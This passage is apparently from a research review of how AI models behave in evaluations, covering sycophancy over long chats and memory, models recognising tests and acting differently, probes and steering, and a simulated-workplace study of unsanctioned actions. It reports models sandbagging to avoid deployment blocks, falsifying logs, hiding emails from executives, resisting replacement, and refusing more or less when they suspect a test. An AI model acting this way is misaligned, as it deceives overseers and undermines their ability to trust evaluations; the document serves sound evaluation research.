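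With p held constant, 100 more messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 points and the rate of relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The effects on flattery and on actively facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero. For example, if 40% of earlier replies were delusional in both a short history and one 300 messages longer, the equation predicts a rate of delusional behaviour about 12 points higher after the longer one.

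This is good evidence that imitation of the same behaviour is not the whole explanation, but it does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Longer conversations also contain more of the user's beliefs and distress, and more of the other 15 behaviours. The experiment did not test unrelated filler or another user's history. If length itself is the cause, any long chat could weaken a model's safeguards, whereas if content is the cause, the danger is greatest in conversations like these.

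The cases at different depths are not fully comparable either, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, Moore and colleagues therefore also plotted results for the same excerpts at every depth. They had chosen excerpts that made sense with little earlier context, so the added messages were rarely needed to follow the conversation.

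Even a long replay may leave out part of what the original model received. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the 20-message excerpts, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of replies in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some drop was inevitable because they had picked the excerpts for their harmful replies. Missing system prompts and stored memory may explain some of the rest.

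Testing conversation depth on GPT-5.4 alone also cannot show whether a long history changes which model looks safest. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes earlier work by Luke Nicholls and colleagues where accumulated context revealed differences between five models, though the script was less controlled.

### Stored memory and agreement with the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) included the filler that DelusionEval lacks. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, producing an average of 34,416 tokens each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest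 that the person had done anything wrong.

Each dilemma appeared with no context, after a student's full chat history, with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history, or after unrelated conversations of the same length as the history. Three of the models show how much the comparison matters:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with unrelated chats | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
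|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | no significant change |

Most of Gemini's 12-point rise in sycophancy also appeared after unrelated chats, which contained nothing about the student. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have attributed the rise to what the model had learned about the student. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish after 55% of the unrelated chats and 38% of the students' own, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude those cases. Like Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4 reacted much more to memory profiles (+33 points) than to full histories (+2). Neither memory profiles nor full histories had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

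Memory profiles are much shorter than the chats they summarise, so length cannot explain their larger effect. But they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused much of that effect. The experiment did not test the same instruction with another student's profile, which would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile's content. Jain and colleagues did check whether sycophancy in the dilemmas rose with how accurately a model could describe the student's personality, and found no significant link.

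The user's details mattered in a different task, in which students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's chat history made no significant difference on average, but ratings were higher when the model could accurately infer the student's politics from it. With each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

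Later work partly supports the finding about memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and found that models agreed with it more often when they used a memory system than when they received the plain chat history. It attributes much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from the chat. One possible reason is that a summary can preserve a user's false belief but drop the discussion around it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also compares memory systems with both an empty memory and the full history, which helps to show whether the effect comes from the stored information or from the way the system stores it.

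Personalisation does not always increase agreement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models answered factual questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. Personal context did not significantly change how often the models agreed with the user for eight of nine models on philosophy questions and seven of nine on law questions. The results may be compatible, since a general profile of a user provides little support for a particular false claim, whereas a stored note containing that claim supports it directly. *PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when a stored belief or personal attribute influences an answer that should not depend on it.

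## Experiments on signs that the model is being tested

Sampling many contexts does not average out the effect of signs of testing, because these signs may be present in every evaluation and almost absent from real use.

Signs of testing distort results only if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently when tested. It can do both without saying that it suspects a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test, and it is verbalised when the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer.

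### Asking models to spot a test

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise tests is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as chats and coding sessions that people had made public. A model reads a transcript and then answers "evaluation" or "deployment" to a probe question, such as whether an end user or an evaluator is likely to receive the output. The researchers ask several probe questions about each transcript. The transcript's score is the share of these questions that the model answers with "evaluation", so four out of five gives 0.8.

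The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of everything, but this does not affect the AUROC if the scores rise without changing order.

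Li and colleagues measured the awareness of 12 judge models, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

A probe question that works for one model may fail for another. GPT-5.4 hardly ever labelled transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it labelled more than 89% of the same transcripts as tests when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers are understandable, since a benchmark can contain a task that somebody really needed done. But an evaluator who asked only about motivation would conclude that GPT-5.4 could not recognise these benchmarks.

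Li and colleagues therefore chose questions separately for each model. They used 20% of the transcripts to test every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. On other transcripts, these combinations had AUROCs up to 0.08 higher than a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1. Only for GPT-5.4 were the two about the same.

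The scores also depend on which assistant wrote the real-use transcripts. When six models judged one another's transcripts, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Having another model rewrite the last few replies did not remove this effect. The mix of chats and agent sessions may also help models tell tests from real use. Agents produced 44% of the real-use transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so labelling every chat a test and every agent session real would give an AUROC of about 0.60 from that difference alone.

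Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, which assumes that models answer the probe questions honestly. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests. If a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, and refuses 30 percentage points more often when it does, its refusal rate will be 18 points higher in tests (0.6 × 30). If flagging has no effect on its refusals, the difference will be zero with the same AUROC.

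### What gives a test away

A model can also identify a test by its format without understanding its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. On chat transcripts, 24 models identified tests better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17.

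The team then paired each format with each purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test items looked casual. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing, because it had been sorting prompts by format. When prompts were in benchmark format, it did very well on test items but misclassified almost every real request.

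Larger models may rely on more than format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked open models to explain their classifications. For models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given. For models of around 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, and another 35% involved recalling a known benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question. The reasons the models gave may not be what determined their answers. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading models.

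The format and an implausible task are signs in the prompt itself, so evaluators cannot remove them by making the system prompt and tools more realistic. In scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. The surrounding context still had some influence, since awareness disappeared when the researchers removed system prompt instructions to reflect on its own thinking from the model's context.

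### What models recognise and what they say

Evaluators often look for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, because this requires no access to its internals. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked whether such mentions match what six open-weight models represent internally. They used a linear probe, a simple measurement on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They built the probe by recording activations for 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences between paired activations to get a direction. A new prompt's probe score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

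In every model, the probe at the best layer distinguished honesty-test items from ordinary user messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet the models' answers rarely showed signs that they recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 items from the honesty test, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model strategically adapts its behaviour). For every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0.

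The probe scores also predicted poorly which items would produce a mention. The rank correlation between probe scores and mentions stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, partly because mentions are rare. Only 6.1% of Olmo3-32B's answers score above 0 for mentions, so even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, with 0.17%, the maximum is about 0.07. A fairer comparison is with a random direction in the model's activations, which correlated with mentions at least as well as the probe did in four of the six models.

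Mentions are also unreliable because sampling is random. Aranguri (2026), in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, calculated the probability that a model would next write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning, whether or not it did. The main experiments used the model Kimi K2.5 and prompts from Fortress, a set of harmful requests. Whether a particular run mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variance in this measure, while whether the same prompt produced a mention in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. This suggests that suspicion depends mainly on the prompt, and that whether a given run mentions it is largely due to chance. With one run per prompt, the measure separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for counting mentions over 100 runs.

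The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. A fall in mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less able to recognise tests.

Models also sometimes reason outside tests about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. None of these cases showed that the model knew where it was running.

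### Telling the model that it is being tested

Experimenters can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping a request fixed and telling the model that the request is part of a test. Telling the model that it is talking to a real user may also change its behaviour, so Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, included a neutral version for comparison. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 items and presented each paraphrase as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, which gives 840 answers per model.

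Nayan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. One version of each request added that the situation was real, and another that a grader would assess the response. The base model in the table is the version of OLMo-3-7B before instruction tuning:

| | Test framing | Real-use framing | Neutral or original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (Burnat and Davidson) | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
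| Refusals, OLMo-3-7B base model (Burnat and Davidson) | 25.7% | 36.4% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, average of 35 models (Nayan and colleagues) | 13.2% | 12.2% | 18.0% |

In the first and third rows, test framing and real-use framing both made models more cautious than the neutral version did. Test framing raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's refusal rate by 11.8 points over the neutral version (p = 0.007). An experimenter who compared only the two framings with each other could have concluded that models ignore signs of testing, because the difference was 4.3 points in the first row, which is not statistically significant, and 1 point in the third. For the base model, only real-use framing made a difference.

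The experiment used only 20 items, and one of them accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Burnat and Davidson present the experiment as a pilot. They averaged over the two paraphrases but left it to a larger study to test whether framing has a bigger effect than paraphrasing.

A larger experiment separates testing from mere monitoring. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Every request followed the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant", either alone or with one of four notes. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate:

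| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks the conversation as a scored safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests for every model in every language, and the increase was significant in 23 of the 24 model-language combinations. In all four models, the odds of refusal also rose more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, so the statement did more than make the models more likely to refuse requests in general.

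The difference between the two logging notes is 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 5.7. Garg and colleagues interpret this as the effect of describing an evaluation without using the word "test". However, the second note also says that the team checks compliance with usage policies. The model may have responded to this reminder of the rules, which would probably make it more cautious in real use too. All four notes also state explicitly what a model would have to infer in an ordinary evaluation, so subtler signs could have a much smaller effect.

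Tests of gender bias raise a similar problem. Gao and Kreiss independently varied whether a prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. In the plainest version of one task, the model had to complete "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear" followed by a physical attribute, such as long hair. In the most test-like version, it had to say which gendered pronoun came to mind. Across six open-weight models, the test-like versions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

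This matches what developers would want a model to do in a bias test. But asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word, so in this report's terms, Gao and Kreiss changed q rather than e. The models may have answered a different question without recognising a test. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses such a test to predict which pronouns a model will use in ordinary writing.

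Evaluators can limit the influence of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by comparing two prompts that look equally artificial. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold. In the other, the bet would send the money if the estimate was below it. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that would send money to the good cause. The two versions look equally like a test, so suspicion alone cannot explain the difference between the estimates, although it might make the difference larger or smaller.

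In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 described the bet as an attempt to manipulate its answer and wrote that it would ignore it. But it then lowered its estimate in several steps from 54 million to 36 million, slightly below the 40 million threshold that would trigger the good donation.

### Adding and removing suspicions in the reasoning

If a model mentions a test and then refuses, the mention may have caused the refusal, or something about the request may have caused both. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by editing the model's reasoning partway through and letting it continue from there.

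These experiments have had conflicting results. Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom (2026) tested Kimi K2.5 on Fortress and found, by Aranguri's summary, that sentences about being tested cause more refusals. Ram Bharadwaj reports that the same work found newer open-weight models mention tests more often, which makes them look safer than they are. Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff (2026) also inserted and removed such sentences in open-weight reasoning models, and Jonnalagadda (2026) describes the effect they found as limited.

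One possible explanation is that models suspect different kinds of test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 Fortress requests, which they had chosen because the model often mentioned tests in response to them. They then sorted the answers by what the reasoning said about a test:

| What the model's reasoning suggests | Share of answers | Refused |
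|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its capabilities, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety, such as whether it will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some requests may make the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, but a comparison of answers to the same requests also showed a large gap. The model complied in 57.3% of answers that mentioned a capability test and 25.2% of those that mentioned a safety test. An experiment that inserts mostly sentences about capabilities could therefore find a much smaller effect on refusals than one that inserts mostly sentences about safety. We don't know whether this explains the difference between the two earlier results.

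Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The results differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. This is evidence that the kind of suspicion matters, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind led to more refusals.

Removing sentences that mention a test worked poorly in Qwen3-32B. When the researchers cut the reasoning just before such a sentence and let the model continue, it produced another one in 66% of cases. So if removal makes no measurable difference, the reason could be that the suspicion came back rather than that it has no effect.

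A model can behave differently in tests and in real use even when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models that researchers had trained to add type hints to Python code more often in tests. Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a program handles, and they are harmless and easy to count. The team resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, we can't infer much from these figures about the size of the effect in ordinary models.

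Jonnalagadda's results support the same conclusion for models without such training. Across 32,170 runs, signs of evaluation in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of evaluation in the reasoning did. This evidence is mostly correlational, and Jonnalagadda's report is a single-author draft.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Steering a model's activations can reduce its suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model does not express that suspicion. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to use type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering it away from the "evaluation" direction made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained signs of a test. Because they had trained the model, they knew how it should behave when it did not suspect a test, which nobody knows for an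 ordinary model.

Anthropic has used steering in its safety tests of commercial models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, describes the experiment in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic looked for internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of which responded to fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

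Anthropic repeated this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one direction associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of tests. The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random directions had much smaller effects, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole result.

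Suppressing a direction can still have effects beyond those its label suggests. For example, a feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent request from a real customer. If Anthropic suppressed that feature, the model could misbehave more because it had become worse at noticing suspicious requests rather than because it no longer believed it was being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier findings that support this objection. One is that directions for suppressing evaluation awareness overlapped with directions that represent the user's intentions. Another is that unrelated control directions worked as well as directions built to suppress evaluation awareness.

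Steering can also change which kind of test a model suspects. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards evaluation awareness, the share of test mentions that were only about safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share only about capabilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have missed this shift, which matters because refusal rates differ greatly between the two kinds.

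Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards the evaluation side of their probe made models mention tests more often, even though the probe's ordinary scores had hardly predicted such mentions. A strong push may have effects that natural variation in the same direction does not. Very strong pushes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

Despite these problems, steering can be a useful stress test. If a model still behaves well when steering suppresses its suspicion of being tested, that is more reassuring than a pass without steering. If it behaves badly, the evaluator has to find out whether steering revealed the bad behaviour or created it. It helps to compare the results with steering along random directions, and to check whether the steered model can still detect requests that are suspicious for other reasons.

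Outside evaluators usually cannot steer commercial models because they have no access to the weights. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from one of Anthropic's system cards in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* links the case to Apollo Research, which had received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

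The model often mentioned being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests had two plausible explanations. It might behave well in real use too, or it might have behaved well only because it suspected a test. The evaluator could not tell which was true, so withholding a verdict was reasonable, although it left outsiders with less evidence about the model.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Jonnalagadda reports that a system prompt announcing a review by safety researchers made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but made qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse them. Claude may have taken the mention of researchers as a legitimate reason to help, but this is a guess, since neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

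Burnat and Davidson also found that Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9 to 20 points less often under test framing than under real-use framing, while OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused more often. This contrast between families depended on the grader. The first grader in effect measured whether the model had helped with the harmful task, while the second checked the response for unsafe content. With the second grader, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was still more cautious in tests, but most of the differences between families were no longer significant. Nayan and colleagues also got different results with different graders. They found 21 significant framing effects among 140 comparisons when a language model graded the responses, and one when they used a keyword search.

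Training can change how a model responds to signs that it is being tested. Instruction tuning raised OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate by 33.6 points under test framing but only 18.6 under real-use framing, so the model went from refusing less often under test framing to refusing more often. OpenAI reports that o3 mentioned alignment testing in 2% of alignment tests at the start of a stage of capabilities training and in 20.6% by the end, although this stage contained no alignment training.

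Later training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In a scenario where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, misbehaviour and reasoning about grading and oversight both rose.

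The incentives in a test matter as well as the fact of being tested. OpenAI told o3 that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased substantially during training only in the first version, where doing badly on purpose would avoid the block. OpenAI told o3 about the evaluation in both versions, so an experiment that varied only this information would have missed the difference.

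A test can also make a model less cautious if the model concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, warn that this may make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues found a related effect in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when they described a task as hypothetical rather than real. The share of clearly compliant answers barely rose, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. An evaluator who counted only refusals would therefore have overstated the increase in harmful help.

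## Experiments that vary many features of a simulated workplace at once

An office assistant's context window may hold a company mission, a colleague's complaint, a deadline and a note about monitoring. An experiment that changes only one of these measures its effect against a single background, and the effect may differ against another. A factorial design varies several features independently, so it averages each feature's effect over many backgrounds.

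In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 features of 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They registered their questions and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and they list the few changes they made later.

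The experiment studies unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in a way that breaks norms or goes against what people intended. GPT-5 checked the transcripts from each environment for one specific action, such as hiding a message from the chief executive. It found the action specified for the environment in 21% of all runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues were less interested in such rates than in what changes them. A model that interferes with its own shutdown in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the test may use a carefully written scenario that might push the model into almost anything. Comparing runs with and without a threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations.

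### Twelve features and 7.4 million combinations

| Strategic features | Other features |
|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned or unwanted actions |
| The company's plans conflict with a goal | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| The model faces replacement or restrictions | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant material (filler) |
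| The unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| People can or cannot read the model's reasoning | Name of the tag around the model's reasoning |

The features on the left should matter to an agent that plans ahead. They come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would still pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division between strategic and non-strategic features as a judgement call.

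The 12 features have between two and eight values each, which gives about 7.4 million combinations. For each run, the team drew every feature's value independently at random instead of testing all the combinations. Each run therefore provides evidence about all 12 features.

### A dispute over a chip order

One environment is set at a fictional company called HeavyTailed, where the model drafts and sends emails for a director named Marcus. A colleague has just announced that he will order AMD chips for the company the next morning. Marcus asks the model to email the colleague with concerns about working conditions in the supply chain and a request to talk before he places the order. The model's behavior counts as unsanctioned if it does not send the email.

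The random draws change other text the model reads. The system prompt may say that practical outcomes take priority over abstract principles, which works against Marcus's request. It may encourage the model to act independently, or say that the company investigates AI systems that disobey users. In one version, buying the rival chips would also lead the company to retire its own AI product.

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length, reversed its decision several times and then asked Marcus whether to go ahead. GPT-5 classified this as unsanctioned, although many managers would welcome the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53% of runs in this environment, while GPT-5 sent it in all 350 of its runs.

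### Odds and the logistic model

The team described the results with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one feature. The odds of the action are exp(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂), so changing a feature multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

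An odds ratio of 2:1 means that a feature doubles the odds of a behaviour, but the resulting change in the rate depends on the starting rate. A rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, which double to 10 to 95, or a rate of 9.5%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. A rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which double to 2 to 1, or a rate of 66.7%, an increase of 16.7 points. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four points.

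The model has no interaction terms, so in it each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. But a feature's effect in percentage points still depends on the others. If two features each have an odds ratio of 4, adding one raises a 5% rate to 17%, and adding the other then raises it to 46%. An evaluator who tested each feature alone and added both increases to the 5% would expect only 30%.

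We don't know how well the assumption holds. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few interactions involving whether the unsanctioned action would work, and none was significant. They did not test others, partly because interactions are harder to estimate than main effects and are probably smaller.

### What changed behaviour and what hardly did

Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to do what people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Three of the four are instructions, which models are meant to follow. The team also ran a separate regression for each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. When giving a goal or adding a conflict had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects, as did statements about whether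 people could read the model's reasoning.

The date had almost no effect across the eight dates used in the scenarios, which ran from July 2024 to April 2026. If those dates had triggered a rule as strong as the one in the sleeper agents, the effect would have stood out. The name of the reasoning tag also made almost no difference, except that one tag, common in published safety tests, had a small effect on the most capable models. Rewording the user's instructions had almost no effect either, which gives a rough noise floor for judging the larger effects.

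Whether the unsanctioned action would work also made little difference. In one case, the user's calendar showed a meeting with the email's recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not have kept the information from them. This should have affected the behavior of a model that chose actions for their consequences. The small effect is some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story, but a calendar entry is easy to miss, whereas the goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs.

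Filler had opposite effects in different model families. To add it, the team might give the model six false security alerts to review instead of two, or 16 emails instead of eight. Anthropic's models then behaved in an unsanctioned way more often and Meta's less often. Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. An average over all 23 models would have hidden most of this. It also means that the amount of clutter in a test can favour one company's models in a comparison. (The extra emails and alerts add both length and content, so the result does not separate the two.)

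The effect of goal conflict seemed to grow with capability and was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models, but this result depended largely on what counted as bad behaviour in one of the 11 environments. In that environment, which involved a chip order, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email even when there was no conflict. The team repeated the analysis without four environments in which the unsanctioned action might be reasonable, including this one. The effects of goals and goal conflicts then shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

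### The share due to strategic features

The preregistered main question was how much of the behaviour the strategic features explain. The team fitted four regressions for each language model, with only the strategic features (A), only the other features (B), all 12 features (C), and no features (D). The letters stand for the log-likelihood of each fit, which is the sum, over all runs, of the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigned to what happened. A higher log-likelihood means better predictions.

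Subtracting D from the other three gives A′, B′ and C′, the improvement due to each set of features. The strategic share is then

(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

Suppose the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60, the other features alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. The two improvements overlap, since 60 and 50 add up to more than 100. The strategic features contribute 60 if they are added first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added after the others. The formula averages these two contributions and divides by the total improvement, which gives 55/100, or 0.55.

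The share was between 30% and 70% for most models and averaged slightly over half. It showed no clear trend with capability. Six of the 23 models had too little informative data for an estimate.

The number is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on which 12 features they chose and how strongly they worded each one. It also doesn't measure how much the features explain in total. To estimate that, the team reran some combinations 29 more times and calculated how well the best possible rule based on the context could predict the outcome. A regression that included extra features specific to each environment achieved about half of that maximum on average, and the 12 shared features alone often achieved much less. The rest presumably comes from combinations of features and from details such as which documents the model read. These results make it harder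 to justify replacing the full context with a short list of its properties.

### Circular analysis

Unsanctioned behaviour is rare, and the first versions of the environments typically produced none. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore revised them until the behaviour appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen changes. Revising the environments this way can bias later comparisons, a problem known as circular analysis.

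A threat that has no effect on a model can seem to matter if the model is sensitive to the exact details of a scenario. For example, one version of a scenario in 20 might trigger a behaviour 30% of the time, while the other 19 trigger it 2% of the time. A researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a version reaches 30%, then deletes the threat to measure its effect. This creates a new version, and if it has the same 1 in 20 chance as any other of having the higher rate, its expected rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. The threat seems to have made the behaviour about nine times as common, but deleting an unrelated detail, such as the weather forecast, would have produced the same expected drop.

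Running both versions thousands of times would not remove the bias, because 30% is the true rate for the version with the threat. The bias comes from how the researcher found that version. In practice, deleting one feature leaves most of a scenario intact, so the rate would usually fall less than in this example.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly drawn combinations of the 12 features, with and without threats, and kept changes that raised the average rate. They also picked the models for these trials at random to avoid tuning the environments to one model.

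Some bias may remain because the draws were uneven. A goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, and so was a threat of some kind, so the team got more feedback on how its changes worked in those conditions. The estimated effects of conflicts and threats could therefore be somewhat too large, though the team considers this a minor problem.

### Environments built to provoke, and models that noticed

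These precautions make comparisons between versions of an environment more reliable, but the environments are still not typical of real use because the team designed them to bring out unsanctioned behaviour. Readers therefore can't use the 21% overall rate to estimate how often models misbehave in real offices. Odds ratios may generalise better than rates, but the experiment cannot show that they do.

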